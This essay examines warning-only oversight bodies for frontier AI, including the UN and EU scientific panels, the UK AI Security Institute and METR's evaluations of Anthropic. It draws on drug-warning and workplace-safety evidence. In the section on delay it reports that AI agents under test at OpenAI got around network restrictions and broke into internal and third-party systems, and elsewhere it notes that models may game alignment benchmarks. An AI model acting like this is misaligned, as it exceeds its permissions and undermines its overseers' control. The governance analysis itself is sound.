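# Warning-only mandates for AI oversight bodies

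## What a warning-only oversight body is

A warning-only oversight body is an organisation that examines a risky activity and publishes findings and warnings about it, but has no power to order, fine or stop anyone, so it depends on others to act. Air accident investigators work roughly this way in many countries, and so do famine monitors and some of the boards that watch for financial crises. Since 2023, governments, the United Nations and private donors have set up several such bodies for artificial intelligence. They focus mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, often over many steps.

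### A ladder of powers

Oversight powers can be ranked by how little choice they leave the party under examination:

1. Advise: give an opinion, usually because somebody asked for one.
2. Warn: raise an alarm about a particular danger, unasked.
3. Require a reply: oblige the recipient to act or to explain in public why not. This is a duty to reply.
4. Inspect: see records, premises or systems whether or not their owner agrees.
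5. Order: make the owner change, halt or withdraw something.
6. Punish: fine the owner, take away a licence or bring a prosecution.

A body can have the power to inspect and still count as warning-only, as long as it has no power to give orders. Many accident investigators, for example, may take charge of wreckage and question witnesses but cannot ground an aircraft. An evaluator with a desk inside an AI company may see more than most government inspectors do, but does not have the power to inspect if the company can withdraw the invitation.

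A warning-only body differs from a regulator, which can use milder measures knowing that it has stronger ones available. It also differs from a standards body, such as the Basel Committee in banking, which sets out good practice and normally leaves others to judge whether a particular firm is in trouble. Campaign groups are harder to distinguish because they also issue warnings, often loudly. But a campaign group begins with an outcome it wants and seldom sees confidential evidence, whereas a warning-only body is supposed to be able to examine the evidence and report that there is little to worry about.

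### The basic terms

Most of the terms used here come from one case in November 2026. METR is a non-profit that studies AI agents, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. The review also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

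The addressee of a warning is the party whose conduct it is meant to change, in this case Anthropic. The trigger is the event, measurement or judgement that counts as grounds for a warning under the mandate, here the crossing of a line that Anthropic drew for itself. A warning is backed if the body that issued it, or another body, can follow it with legal force. METR's warning was not backed, because METR has no legal force and its review starts no legal procedure.

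A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. Suppose METR had gone much further and announced that the July models were about to cause a disaster. That would have been a false alarm only if there would have been no disaster even if Anthropic had carried on as before. If Anthropic had withdrawn the models and no disaster had followed, that alone would not show whether the warning was false or had prevented a disaster. A miss is serious harm that occurs without a warning, or after one that came too late to use. METR's review appeared sixteen weeks after the date of the models it discussed. If those models had done serious harm in August, that harm would have counted as a miss, however accurate the review's reasoning.

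### The AI bodies on or near the warning rung

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) call for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, allow the panel to add thematic briefs when it sees a need, and exclude military AI from its scope. The UN's *FAQ* describes the panel as an "early-warning system" that does not set or enforce rules, and says its findings do not need UN approval.

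The EU has a scientific panel under its 2024 AI Act. The European Commission announced the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of the panel can send a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for such models. The office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act.

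The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, tests leading models before their release, and informs British and allied governments about emerging risks.

METR is a non-governmental organization funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive employee-like access to the company in October 2026 and will publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

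| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it may warn | In public? | Legal force behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | UN member states and the public | Yes | None |
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | The AI Office | Opinions yes, with exceptions; no rule that alerts be public | Yes, the AI Office and the Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK and allied governments; companies it tests | In part, through research reports | No regulator with a duty to follow up |
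| METR | Nobody outside METR; companies decide whether to admit it | Companies, governments and the public | Yes, after companies redact confidential material | None |

Only the EU panel can issue a warning backed by a regulator's powers, and the public is less likely to hear its warnings than any other body's. Its secretariat must publish the experts' names, their opinions and the conclusions of hearings online. This list does not mention alerts, which the panel sends through a secure interface to the AI Office, a separate party from the developer whose conduct is at stake. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes, so secrecy weakens the panel less than it would weaken METR, which has little besides publication to work with.

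### Why stop at warnings

The usual practical argument for a warning-only body is that it can be set up quickly, because a body that cannot force anyone to act needs less law behind it. Britain had a Foundation Model Taskforce running in April 2023 and, as the OECD recounts, built the AI Safety Institute on it after the Bletchley Park summit that November. But the members also have to be appointed quickly, which did not happen in the EU. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission meant to rely on its scientific panel's alerts from August 2025 until its full investigative powers began a year later. The Commission did not announce the panel's members until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months there was nobody to send an alert.

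Consent matters more at the international level. The United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the UN panel's members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Inquirer quoted the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, and the panel went ahead because it needs nothing from the US government. A panel with a right to inspect American AI companies would have needed that government's cooperation, and on this evidence would not have got it.

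A third reason is that nobody yet knows enough to give good orders. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. (Cotra works at METR but writes there for herself.) An order has to rest on a standard that the addressee failed to meet, whereas an oversight body can publish a finding along with its doubts, and other researchers can then criticize it. This argument seems right for now, though it weakens with every standard the field agrees on.

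Both the experts and the methods are scarce. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and advises the British institute. The British institute helps fund METR, which also has a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. With so few experts, some overlap is probably unavoidable, but four warnings from overlapping groups are weaker evidence than four independent ones.

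Another argument for a warning-only mandate is that a stronger body might do harm or be compromised by others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor inside each laboratory with authority to halt certain actions, and acknowledges several risks. The supervisor could disrupt safe work if the threshold for a stop is too low, or let danger through if it is too high. The company might also choose who works on the supervising team, or negotiate a list of triggers that never constrains it. A mistaken warning does less harm because the addressee can refuse it.

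A body that gives up the power to issue orders can still be captured. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. METR's refusal of company money addresses part of this complaint, but the social ties remain, and the company receiving the warnings still controls METR's access.

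### The objection from control

The main objection to all these reasons is that keeping a dangerous technology under control requires someone who can say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to use that capacity. Under this definition, the ability to warn, audit, publish a report or recommend a stop does not count as control, so independent evaluators, who "can look and warn, but not stop", do not have it.

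The definition rests on a comparison with bank supervision, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited as a precedent for letting evaluators in. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three features that Amodei's plan leaves out. The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. The final step is an action, such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. METR already has something like the first feature, since the companies do not fund it, but it lacks the other two.

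Delay makes the problem worse. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. These engineers were insiders with full access and the authority to shut the agents down. An outside body that can only warn has to notice the same signs, agree on what they mean, publish a warning, and then wait for someone else to decide what to do.

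The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, made a similar criticism of the British arrangement in a July report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The research group credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but found it reliant on voluntary cooperation from companies and disconnected from regulatory action. It called for a regulator that can compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when harm appears. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

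The objection is hard to dispute as a point about wording. A body that can only warn does not control anything, and a company that presents its evaluators as the kind of check used in banking is overselling them. But a body with the power to refuse may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves recount the case of Credit Suisse. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank, used many of them, and voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

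They propose starting with publication, which a laboratory can do alone and at once, rather than with the power to stop. A contract and then a law would follow. They support this sequence with fifty older institutions, from the referee to the product recall, almost all of which they say began as a single rule. The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because they picked the examples to illustrate their argument, and such a collection is unlikely to include bodies that began with publication and never went further. Their nearest precedent, the New York clearing house, examined its member banks and published what it found long before the United States had a central bank. But it could also suspend or expel members, so it was never a warning-only body.

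The most damaging part of the objection, if true, comes from the theory of responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. According to that theory, mild measures work because harsher ones can follow, and a warning has little effect once its recipient knows that no order will come. METR and the UN panel would then be failing even at warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues adopt this claim without testing it on AI companies. The claim is about how recipients behave, so it can be checked against decades of responses to warning-only bodies in other fields.

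## How a public warning can change conduct without force

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory focuses entirely on the powers behind a warning, but a warning can also work through people over whom the issuing body has no power. The addressee may learn something it did not know. Its customers, investors, insurers or staff may turn against it. Rivals and governments may discover that they share a worry and can act on it together. Another body may use its own powers. Once a danger is on public record, the addressee can no longer tell a court that it did not know about it.

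### New information and the drug-warning record

The simplest route works only if the person warned did not already know of the danger, believes the warning and has a better option. Doctors come close to meeting these conditions. They prescribe many medicines, cannot follow the research on all of them, and often have an alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, warns doctors about dangers that emerge after a drug goes on sale, and researchers can compare the number of prescriptions before and after a warning.

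In *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors*, Dusetzina and her colleagues (2011) screened 1,432 articles published between 1990 and 2010 and reviewed 49 of them, covering 16 classes of drug. The effect of a warning depended on what the FDA recommended. Calls for more laboratory tests or closer monitoring had no large or lasting effect, and repeating them added little. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together reduced the practice, but mostly after a year or more, or after repeated warnings. When the FDA advised against a drug for one group of patients, prescriptions fell for that group and for others. Responses to general cautions varied widely.

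Specific and repeated messages had more effect, and doctors dropped a drug faster if they had a substitute. But prescribing changed even though, as Dusetzina also found, patients and physicians were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations. Much of what reached them was probably just that the drug was dangerous. That would explain why the effect spread to other patients, and why monitoring, which requires a doctor to know the details, hardly changed.

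*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares the effects in Scotland of two warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. The evidence of an effect is much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one. The paper links this difference to how regulators designed and distributed the warnings, and notes that warnings have more effect when they state clearly what prescribers should do.

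This literature probably overstates the effects of warnings. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that many evaluations compare prescribing before and after a warning without allowing for the existing trend, and that better designs tend to give smaller or mixed results. Most of the 49 studies also relied on insurance or pharmacy claims, and only one used death records, so they are much better evidence that warnings changed what doctors did than that they made patients safer.

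### The antidepressant dispute

A third of the studies in Dusetzina's review concerned antidepressants. In 2003 the FDA began warning that these drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, a prominent notice on the label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. An analysis of trials had found that suicidal thinking or behaviour was about twice as common in young patients taking the drugs as in those taking a placebo. The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients on antidepressants more closely.

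In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (2014), Lu, Zhang and colleagues examined the records of 11 health plans serving about 10 million people. Using an interrupted time series, they projected the trend from before the FDA's warnings and compared it with what followed. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It was also 14.5% below among adults aged 30 to 64, whom the warnings did not cover. Hospital treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, the study's proxy for suicide attempts, was 22% higher than projected among adolescents and 34% higher among young adults. Those percentages rest on small numbers, about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people. Completed suicides did not change in any age group.

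Critics attacked the proxy in seven letters to the BMJ, which had published the study. By the paper's figures, about four in five such poisonings are suicide attempts, but the measure captures only 38% of all attempts. When Lu and colleagues counted poisonings by any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 14% and the increase among young adults disappeared.

A later review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), concludes more firmly that the warnings did harm. It accepts 11 of 34 studies as well enough designed, and reports that mental health care declined after the warnings and that poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. In spring 2026, Khan and co-authors went further in *Regulation*, a Cato Institute magazine,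 and blamed the boxed warning for a rise in youth suicide.

Stone, Mosholder and Hammad (2026), in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning*, replied that the dates do not fit. Youth prescribing fell by 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, but youth suicide rates also fell. Prescribing had returned to its 2004 level by 2011, at least two years before suicides among girls began to rise steeply. They also doubted that the warning caused the whole drop in prescribing. Manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006 as well-known brands lost their patents, and in 2005 prescribing fell in every age group up to 54.

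All three have worked for the FDA or on the evidence behind its warning, so they are partly defending their own work. One of their figures also makes their case look stronger than it is. The suicide rate among girls aged 10 to 14 was 46% lower in 2007 than in 2004, but the 2004 rate was unusually high, and in their own table the 2007 rate is close to the 2003 rate. The timing argument still holds, because suicide rates were falling in the years when prescriptions fell.

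It seems fairly clear that treatment declined, including among people the FDA did not intend to warn, though reduced marketing may explain part of the decline. It is much less clear that more young people died as a result. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), is now adding its own boxed warning to the leaflets that come with antidepressants, and says the aim is "not to discourage use". Judging by the American record, a regulator cannot count on a warning to bring closer monitoring without also reducing treatment.

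### Customers, investors and workers

People outside a company can punish it even if the body that issued the warning cannot. To do so, they have to hear the warning, care about the danger, and have a way to hurt the company. The best measurement of this effect comes from American workplaces.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers for safety violations. In 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly. An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but crossing the cutoff made a press release 25 to 30 percentage points more likely. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this jump to isolate the effect of the publicity, a method called regression discontinuity. The paper focused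 on the effect at other workplaces that had probably seen the news.

According to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. An OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of a single press release. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more, counting only inspected workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

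The draft also gives reasons to believe the effect is real. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, whatever their distance from the fined workplace. There was no effect at arbitrary cutoffs, and before 2009 there was an effect at $40,000 only in the regions that already used that cutoff. Serious accidents fell too. In the three years after a fine just above the cutoff, neighbouring workplaces in the same sector had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or multiple hospitalisations, though this estimate is less certain because such events are rare.

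Johnson found this improvement only where unions were strong. The most likely explanation is that employers feared what their own workers would do with the information, and workers with no bargaining power could do little. In slides from a later talk, Johnson (2022) also reports a larger effect in areas with robust local newspapers. A press release is unlikely to achieve much if nobody reads it or if its readers have no leverage.

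Frontier AI companies have few outsiders of this kind. Their customers benefit from the models, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Insurers raise their prices only for harms they expect to pay for. Investors have mostly bet on speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors with that much at stake are more likely to punish a delay than a bad review from an evaluator.

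Staff are the nearest equivalent to Johnson's unions, since AI companies compete hard for researchers and would suffer if they left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary. But Amodei and other senior executives also signed, and employees who sign a statement alongside their chief executive are not yet putting pressure on their employer.

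### Warnings with force behind them

A body without powers can also alert one that has them. Something like this happened with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. According to *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* warnings, the health system for American veterans added its own safety measures after the FDA's early communications and a label change, and its doctors then prescribed the drug less. The study could not separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the health system's own guidance, and it raises the possibility that the drop in prescriptions harmed public health, since fewer smokers got help.

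This route needs a second body that has authority over the conduct, enough time, and the will to act. For frontier AI, that authority is still patchy. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and complained that legislation moves very slowly. A warning issued before legislation grants that authority has to rely on the other routes.

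The two bodies of evidence above are also limited because OSHA and the FDA can back their warnings with enforcement. Johnson compares employers who received a fine and a press release with employers who received only a fine, so he never observes publicity alone. OSHA's inspectors had used legal powers to find the violations, and managers who read about them knew that OSHA could inspect their workplaces next.

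Johnson tests whether fear of OSHA explains the result. Violations that a press release did not describe fell at least as much as those it did. This counts against the idea that managers read the release as a hint about which rules OSHA was enforcing, but fear could still explain the result, because a manager who simply expects an inspection has reason to fix everything. Johnson also cites a study by Shimshack and Ward (2005) of inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect, which is the pattern Ayres and Braithwaite would expect.

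The drug evidence is a slightly better guide to what a warning can do without enforcement behind it. The FDA can order label changes and take drugs off the market, but it does not supervise individual doctors, so a doctor who ignored the antidepressant warning faced no penalty from the agency. Doctors still responded, but the warning came from the agency that decides which drugs Americans may buy. Neither set of studies can show how many doctors would have changed their prescribing if a donor-funded group like METR had published the same warning.

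### Knowledge on the record

A dated public warning makes it hard for a company to argue later that it was unaware of a danger, and courts in negligence cases commonly ask whether the defendant knew or should have known. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as a disadvantage that a laboratory accepts when it publishes its own safety decisions, because it can no longer claim that "nobody knew". An outside body can impose the same disadvantage without the laboratory's consent.

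The threat of a lawsuit affects conduct in advance only if somebody can sue, trace the harm to the company, and win enough to matter. Doctors work under that threat. Stone and colleagues argue that moving the antidepressant warning out of its box would not reassure a doctor who worries about litigation, because plaintiffs' lawyers would find it elsewhere on the label. The threat can also push people towards the wrong precaution. A doctor is harder to blame for the side effects of a drug she never prescribed, so withholding treatment may feel safer than prescribing it and watching the patient closely. An AI company might similarly protect itself by running fewer tests or writing less down.

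Courts are least useful against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns and a verdict comes years after the event. A further warning also removes little deniability from a company whose chief executive has already described the danger in public essays.

### The company that cannot slow down alone

A warning that only informs the leading AI companies of a danger will probably not change their conduct, because they already know there is one. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and its co-founder Jack Clark compared his position to driving a car with no brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026). In September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

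The belief that slowing down alone would be futile keeps these companies from doing so. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, a laboratory that paused while the rest continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

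An example with invented numbers shows what a warning would have to change. Suppose one of two rival companies rates the outcomes as 10 if both slow down, 12 if it races while its rival slows, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. Racing scores 2 points more than slowing whatever the rival does, so the company races even if it is certain that its rival will slow.

Suppose a warning convinces the company that racing is dangerous even for the winner, and the company lowers the 12 to 6. It no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma, because its best choice now depends on what its rival does. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is greater than one third.

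If the warning comes in a private briefing, the company changes its mind about the danger but learns nothing about its rival. It may put *p* at a fifth and keep racing. The rival may have had the same briefing, reached the same conclusion, and be racing for the same reason. If the warning is public, each company knows that the other has read it, and that the other knows this too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it can push *p* past one third without any threats. Common knowledge doesn't help if a company still believes it would gain by racing while the others hold back, and only an enforceable agreement or a law would stop that company.

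The September statements made the worry nearly common knowledge, but the companies still maintained that none of them could slow down alone. One reason may be that each company benefits if its rivals slow down, which gives them grounds to discount what it says. An independent body has no such interest. Unlike general expressions of concern, its warning could also name a specific point, such as a measured capability, at which every company would expect the others to slow down.

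The companies would then need to know whether their rivals had slowed. A body without enforcement powers might still be useful for this. METR already has a team inside Anthropic, and Altman has committed OpenAI to letting evaluators in on similar terms. An evaluator working inside both companies could report publicly on whether each was keeping its word, for as long as both allowed it to stay.

Governments can do more because a law binds every company in a country, but the problem returns between countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites. That is a good precedent for rivals accepting checks, but those inspections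 were part of a negotiated treaty, so they are weak evidence that a published warning would lead anyone to negotiate.

A public warning can also make a race between AI companies worse. Anthropic's competitors could learn from METR's November review how far the company might have got with automated research. A competitor that reads such a review mainly as news of a rival's lead has a reason to hurry. The risk is smaller when a body examines several companies and publishes its findings on them together.

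## Access to evidence and the right to publish it

An evaluator can report on several AI companies together only if each company lets it see the evidence and publish its findings. A regulator that loses either permission can issue an order or go to court, but a warning-only body usually cannot. Whoever grants these permissions therefore controls most of what a warning-only body can do.

A company can restrict an evaluator's access without withdrawing permission, by declining particular requests or handing over summaries instead of records. It can then veto the report, delete parts of it, delay it, or insist that a reply appear alongside it. Outsiders may not notice, because they still see an evaluator at work and a report at the end.

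### Access by law, by contract and from public material

Some bodies have a legal right to evidence, as accident investigators do to wreckage. American manufacturers must report serious product hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for household goods. The EU's scientific panel has a weaker right under the AI Act. It can ask the European Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do it. A company cannot cancel legal access, but it can dispute the scope of a request and respond slowly. The law that gives a body access to a company's files may also restrict what the body can say about them, as the CPSC has found.

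METR gets access to AI companies by agreement. A willing company may show an outside evaluator things that no legislator would have thought to list in a statute, and can explain what they mean. But the company can also end that access, and it has most of the bargaining power over what the evaluator may publish.

A body can avoid both problems by working only from public material, as the UN panel largely has to, because no company can withdraw that access or edit the result. The company still decides what becomes public, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how much that mattered in one case. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added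 that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean well short of two.

METR also learned when unreleased models had become available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who follows only public launches cannot know that a newer model is already helping to build its successor.

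### The terms at Anthropic

METR's present access stems from a commitment Amodei made in his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown. He asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Gyges quotes the passage in full), and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. The evaluators were to verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Later that month Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

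Anthropic announced on 15 October that the access had begun. The six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's donors pay for the work. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new donor commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic contributes free tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for the use of their models.

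METR decides what to conclude, and Anthropic has given up any veto over publication. Anthropic can still redact confidential material before a report appears. According to EconoTimes, it can redact only predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them. If that is right, the categories are a weak limit on what Anthropic can remove.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right, covering "any non-public information". The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, because METR had started that assessment in August, two months before the announcement. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

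METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models.

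Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no reason to think that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But outsiders would particularly like to know how a company divides its computing power when it calls for a slowdown while racing its competitors. METR disclosed that the check had been dropped but could do nothing more.

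### What the redactions left

METR was free to publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds.

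A reader can still check some of the argument. METR gives a benchmark-based estimate with its margin of error, shows how far the estimate moves under other assumptions, and lists reasons it might be too high or too low. It also includes a table of the evidence it saw but could not describe publicly, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader therefore knows roughly what is missing, but cannot judge how much it should count.

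This matters more because the hidden evidence does not clearly support one conclusion. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Brinsa notes that METR's own team was not unanimous. Other experts most need to see ambiguous evidence, because they might interpret it differently. Without access to it, they can accept or ignore METR's judgement, but they cannot correct it.

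Earlier omissions from METR's published work had been much less serious. Lucas Sato of METR said that its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions or the tone, and that METR had not intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

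The wording of a contract does not predict very well how much evidence a published review will lose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older and harsher terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had relied on a single internal report, so they probably had few secrets to reveal. The assessment with far deeper access was not subject to a veto, yet it lost most of its best evidence. An evaluator with more access will reach better conclusions but be able to publish less of the reasoning behind them.

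METR's right to disclose redactions is more useful because METR uses it routinely. If an evaluator mentioned redactions only when it chose to complain, readers would learn nothing from a report without a complaint. METR puts a redaction statement near the top of its risk reviews, even when there is little to declare, so a missing statement would be a warning sign. Each important cut then has some downside for the company, because readers learn of it.

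### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges's essay appeared in September, before the detailed terms, but most of its complaints still apply. Gyges objects to the social ties between METR and Anthropic, and also to METR's size. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what the company is doing, let alone check it.

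The complaint about money concerns both tokens and donors. Tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so Gyges counts millions of dollars' worth of them as payment, while accepting that METR would never resell them. The donor Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR split off from. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone understood Coefficient's money for RAND would end up with METR, but admits to having no proof.

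Gyges also argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they do not "play nice". The company could instead have signed an agreement giving a professional auditor enforceable powers, and chose not to.

METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR openly lists companies that have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the Anthropic assessment, it mostly used the tokens to analyse data.

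Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It presents deep access as a substitute for full publication, because some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That aim is reasonable, but without full publication the public has to take more on trust, which makes the evaluator's independence more important.

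METR's record is better than Gyges's description suggests. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too badly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access in August, so METR lost nothing by being critical on that occasion.

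Little was at stake in May, however. The November assessment looks like a harder test because Anthropic was then preparing for what might be the largest stock market flotation ever (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though investors may well have taken faster progress as good news. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR were about to publish something that could stop a major release.

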